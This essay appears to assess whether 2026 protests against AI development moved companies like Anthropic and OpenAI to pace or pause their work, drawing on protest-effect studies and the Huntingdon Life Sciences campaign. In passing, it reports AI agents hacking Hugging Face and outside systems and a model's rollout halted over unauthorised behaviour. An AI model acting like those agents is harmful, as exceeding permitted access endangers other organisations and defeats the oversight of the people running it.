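β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is the share's usual return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from trading before the protest. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises 1%. The share should then rise 1.2%, so if it rises only 0.5%, its abnormal return is −0.7%.

The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the protests cut share prices by 0.4% to 1.0% on average, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after, and that the falls were bigger when newspaper stories were longer. The researchers had expected large crowds and boycotts to do more damage, but found no evidence that either did. King told BYU News that a protester's best weapon was "the media giving the story a lot of space".

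This is encouraging for a movement whose marches draw a few hundred people, though King and Soule also found that protest did less harm to companies the press had already covered heavily, since investors had other information about them. Protest did more harm when it concerned workers or customers. Few companies get more coverage than OpenAI and Anthropic, and human extinction isn't a typical worker or customer issue. The sample also leaves out protests the newspaper didn't report, so the average doesn't apply to events like Stop AI's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, which only one outlet attended.

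Nobody can yet repeat the study for the AI companies. OpenAI has no public shares, and Google DeepMind is a small part of Alphabet's business. Anthropic's shares had traded for only seven days by the end of November 2026, too few to estimate α and β. They rose 15.9% on the seventh day, a swing that would hide the effect of a typical protest.

A lower share price is also not a concession. King (2011) distinguished between two ways boycotts put pressure on companies, through the loss of sales or other resources and through bad publicity. Callender is relying on bad publicity. In an earlier study of boycotts between 1990 and 2005, King found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott got a lot of press and when their reputation had already been slipping.

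Campaigners can put strong pressure on a company when they can reduce its sales. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (Soule, 2021) lists a 4.7% drop in sales after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and $50 million that Fruit of the Loom lost in a 2009 boycott over a factory it had closed in Honduras. The company later agreed to rehire the workers, the kind of result Soule calls a concrete concession rather than a symbolic one. The protesters who chained OpenAI's door on a Saturday caused no comparable loss, and the company has far more to lose by slowing down. In July 2026, Axios listed the obstacles to a slowdown and estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

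### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Few campaigns have relied on naming people as heavily as the one against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. A television programme in 1997 showed its staff hitting beagles, and in 1999 activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close it down. They published the names and home addresses of its directors and employees, and then of people at its banks, insurers, customers and suppliers.

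The method worked on the partners because each could drop one client without losing much business. The Royal Bank of Scotland stopped lending to Huntingdon in 2001. The insurance broker Marsh and the auditor Deloitte & Touche later withdrew, and in 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of Huntingdon's parent company on the day its shares were due to start trading. But the company survived, as the British government arranged banking and insurance for it when no private firm would, and it found new lenders. It was still testing on animals when it merged into a larger business in 2015.

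Much of the campaign's effect came from fear. Masked men beat the managing director, Brian Cass, with pickaxe handles outside his home in 2001, and other people connected with the company found firebombs under their cars. SHAC said it didn't organise violence, but American and English courts held its leaders responsible for a campaign of intimidation. An American jury convicted six activists and the group's American branch in 2006. In 2009 an English court sentenced seven people to between four and eleven years for conspiracy to blackmail.

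The campaign changed the law, but in the company's favour. In 2005 Britain made it a specific offence to use crimes or threats to get firms to stop dealing with animal research organisations. In 2006 the United States passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which extended existing law to cover people and businesses connected with such organisations.

AI campaigners can't take much encouragement from the withdrawal of Huntingdon's partners, because nobody can tell how many left because they were named and how many left out of fear. A group that keeps its promise of nonviolence should expect fewer withdrawals. AI companies' partners would also find it harder to leave. Deloitte could easily do without Huntingdon's fees, but Nvidia would lose a large part of its business if it stopped supplying AI developers.

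### The reasons companies gave in 2026

Anthropic asked in June 2026 for a coordinated way to pause AI development. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026), the company warned that AI was improving so quickly that people might lose control of it. Amodei made a similar complaint about speed in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

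In July OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which blamed competition and a lack of tools to coordinate a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they "don't want a pause" but want the option of one.

After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, and then released the model to a limited set of users. In early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace (quoted in Sloan (2026), *Pacing consensus*).

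Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He wrote that he was calling for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and asked for coordination between companies and then between countries. Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. He said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Musk also backed the essay, while Hassabis approved of its direction but said the details needed working through.

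On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. The signatories said every company should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", according to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that Zuckerberg also spoke at the White House about the need for public confidence.

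Anthropic's delay came last. On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher safety standard. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

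| Date | What changed | Kind of effect | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Anthropic asks for an option to pause | Statement | Speed of progress; risk of losing control |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the employees' letter | Statement | Competition; no tools for slowing together |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI suspends training for about two weeks | Temporary pause | The Hugging Face breach |
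| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit evaluators | Statement, then practice | AI speeding up research; the breach |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Practice | Its researchers' worries about unauthorised behaviour |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary promise about practice | Safety; trust of customers and the public |
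| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks | Temporary pause | A higher safety standard |

None of these reasons is a march, a blockade or a hunger strike. Public opinion is cited only in the accord. Protests could have influenced that opinion, but most Americans already wanted more AI regulation before the large marches of 2026 began.

### Whether protest mattered anyway

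Executives might keep quiet about protesters who had influenced them. Publicly crediting a hunger strike would encourage more of them, so we would expect Amodei to stay silent whether or not the protests affected him. The order of events is better evidence of whether they did.

The dates and the marchers' demands largely rule out the September march as a cause of the September promises. Amodei's essay appeared five days before the march. The accord came twelve days after it, but contains neither the pause nor the global treaty that the marchers had asked for. It does include a promise to make sure that models don't hack other systems "in unintended ways", which is plainly about the summer's break-ins. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures between 21 July and 18 September of hacking by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google models, and attributes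 the growing support for caution to such incidents.

According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If OpenAI's leaders ignored colleagues who knew the systems, protesters probably didn't persuade them either.

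The delay coincided more closely with Callender's fast, but Anthropic had probably decided on it before the fast had gone on long enough to worry anyone. Amodei announced the delay on the eighth day, in an essay that proposed limits on recursive self-improvement, which Callender wants Anthropic to stop. By then, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and set up restricted computing clusters, which must have taken longer than a week. Its plan to start pretraining in November also suggests that it made the decision earlier.

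If the protests affected company policy, the most likely example is Anthropic's statement in June. Three months earlier, marchers outside its office had asked Amodei to promise a conditional pause. In the statement, Anthropic's research institute wrote that it would "expect" to slow down or pause on similar terms. A breach that nobody yet knew about can't explain the statement. However, Amodei had reportedly said much the same in Davos two months before the march, and Anthropic could see from its own work how fast AI was speeding up research. An internal email or a former employee's recollection that the march prompted the wording would settle the matter, but none has become public.

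The executives might also have had commercial motives that they would prefer not to mention. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would help Anthropic commercially, because an established company can easily afford regulation that a new one would struggle to pay for. Critics also called the September essay marketing for the share offering. Amodei could have had either motive and still been sincerely worried, but both are further reasons he might have acted as he did without any protest.

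In the second essay, Amodei describes one kind of outside pressure that he thinks works very well. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that he sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in. Even so, a protest that led ten sought-after engineers to refuse a job at OpenAI, and say why, might do more than a much larger one that OpenAI's recruiters never heard about. Recruiters' notes would show whether any protest has led candidates to do this.

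### How much changed

The biggest change was in what companies said. In 2023 neither Amodei nor Altman signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, and by September 2026 both wanted the industry to slow down. But they support pacing AI development, which is less than the protesters want. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

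Trazzi's conditional pause addresses the "infeasible" objection in that sentence, since nobody has to stop until everybody agrees to, but not the "undesirable" one. Zvi thinks Amodei was probably worried about an American pause that China didn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, which is close to the yes-or-no question that marchers planned to ask Amodei in the summer.

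Companies also changed their practices, though less than they had promised. Zvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. The evaluators' independence is also a problem. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator, which gives Accenture a reason not to upset its client. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but by early December Zvi was already reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra as the newest frontier model.

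Binding rules have changed least. The main one is SB 53, California's law on developers' safety frameworks. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a day before Reichstadter ended his fast, but its origins long predate the fast. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by the same senator exactly a year before he signed SB 53. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and legislators drew on their report. The law's effect on practice is uncertain. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

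Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist. It is the proposal in Congress closest to the protesters' demands, but Trump opposes even a slowdown. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the next Senate. Even if all of them voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. To override a veto, it would need eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

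Amodei's proposed legislation is milder than the ban but would still be a large change. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model, government agencies or licensed organisations would test it, and regulators could block it if they found the risks unacceptable. He also suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said this would still let the industry get "dangerously close to the line", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

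Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked the essay but didn't believe Anthropic would act on it. He said the company had so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has said that passing his principles will be one of his top priorities. Campaigners can hold him to that because Anthropic's support for bills is public and rivals can't prevent it.

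The two pauses of 2026 were short, and each covered only part of one company's work. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in an industry whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks did before.

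Anthropic also did not have to pause to sell its shares. It went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record, while protesters blocked its doors. According to Common Dreams, Amodei published his essay on the night of 30 November. If so, the 15.9% jump in the shares that day does not show that investors approved of the delay, because the market had closed before they could read the essay.

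| Campaign | Demand | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race | Every chief executive promises a conditional pause | No such promise; Amodei calls pausing undesirable |
| PauseAI | A treaty halting frontier development | No treaty; the White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI | A bill in Congress, not passed |
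| The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project | Strong outside oversight of OpenAI | Outside evaluators admitted voluntarily, with limited access |
| Callender | An end to RSI, lobbying for a treaty, or product warnings | Amodei proposes a waiting period; Anthropic keeps using AI in its research |

The watchdogs came closest to getting what they wanted. Companies could grant their request while continuing to train models, and the breach gave the companies a strong reason to do so.

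### Making a slowdown discussable

Campaigners could accept all of this and still claim some credit. In their view, protests rarely cause a particular decision, but they make an idea respectable enough for powerful people to discuss when a crisis comes. Political scientists call the range of acceptable ideas the Overton window. The breach at Hugging Face might have led only to better computer security if nobody had spent three years demanding a pause.

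This could well be true, but it's hard to test, because almost any change in opinion after a protest would seem to confirm it. Another explanation also fits the facts. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thought Amodei's essay would be well received because Coxon's resignation had brought safety concerns into the mainstream and the hacks had made the danger real. He didn't list the protests as a reason.

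If protests widened the debate, reporters and legislators should have raised the idea of a pause more often after a large protest, before a breach or resignation gave them another reason to. Politicians from cities with protests should have taken up the issue sooner than similar politicians elsewhere, and their staff should remember the protests as the reason. Later proposals from officials and executives should also include the protesters' own ideas.

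Some of the wording can already be traced, mostly to sources other than the protesters. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' letter. In discussing the history of the idea, he went back to the open letter of March 2023, published two months before PauseAI's first protest, and said a pause would have made little sense then. Sanders and Casar's bill is much closer to the protesters' language, but Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026 and could have got the idea of a ban from them.

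Voters may have had more influence on politicians than either group. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash in November's elections, and cites a poll in which 67% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Given those figures, members of Congress can safely discuss the subject even without marches.

The fairest test of whether the marches changed the debate would cover the four months between the march of 21 March and 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the breach. Protesters were already asking for a conditional pause, but the public didn't yet know that AI agents had attacked a company. Researchers could count how often newspapers and members of Congress mentioned a pause in each week of that period, and check whether mentions rose after the marches of March and July or only when companies released new models. A rise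 only after the marches would be the first good evidence that they had an effect.
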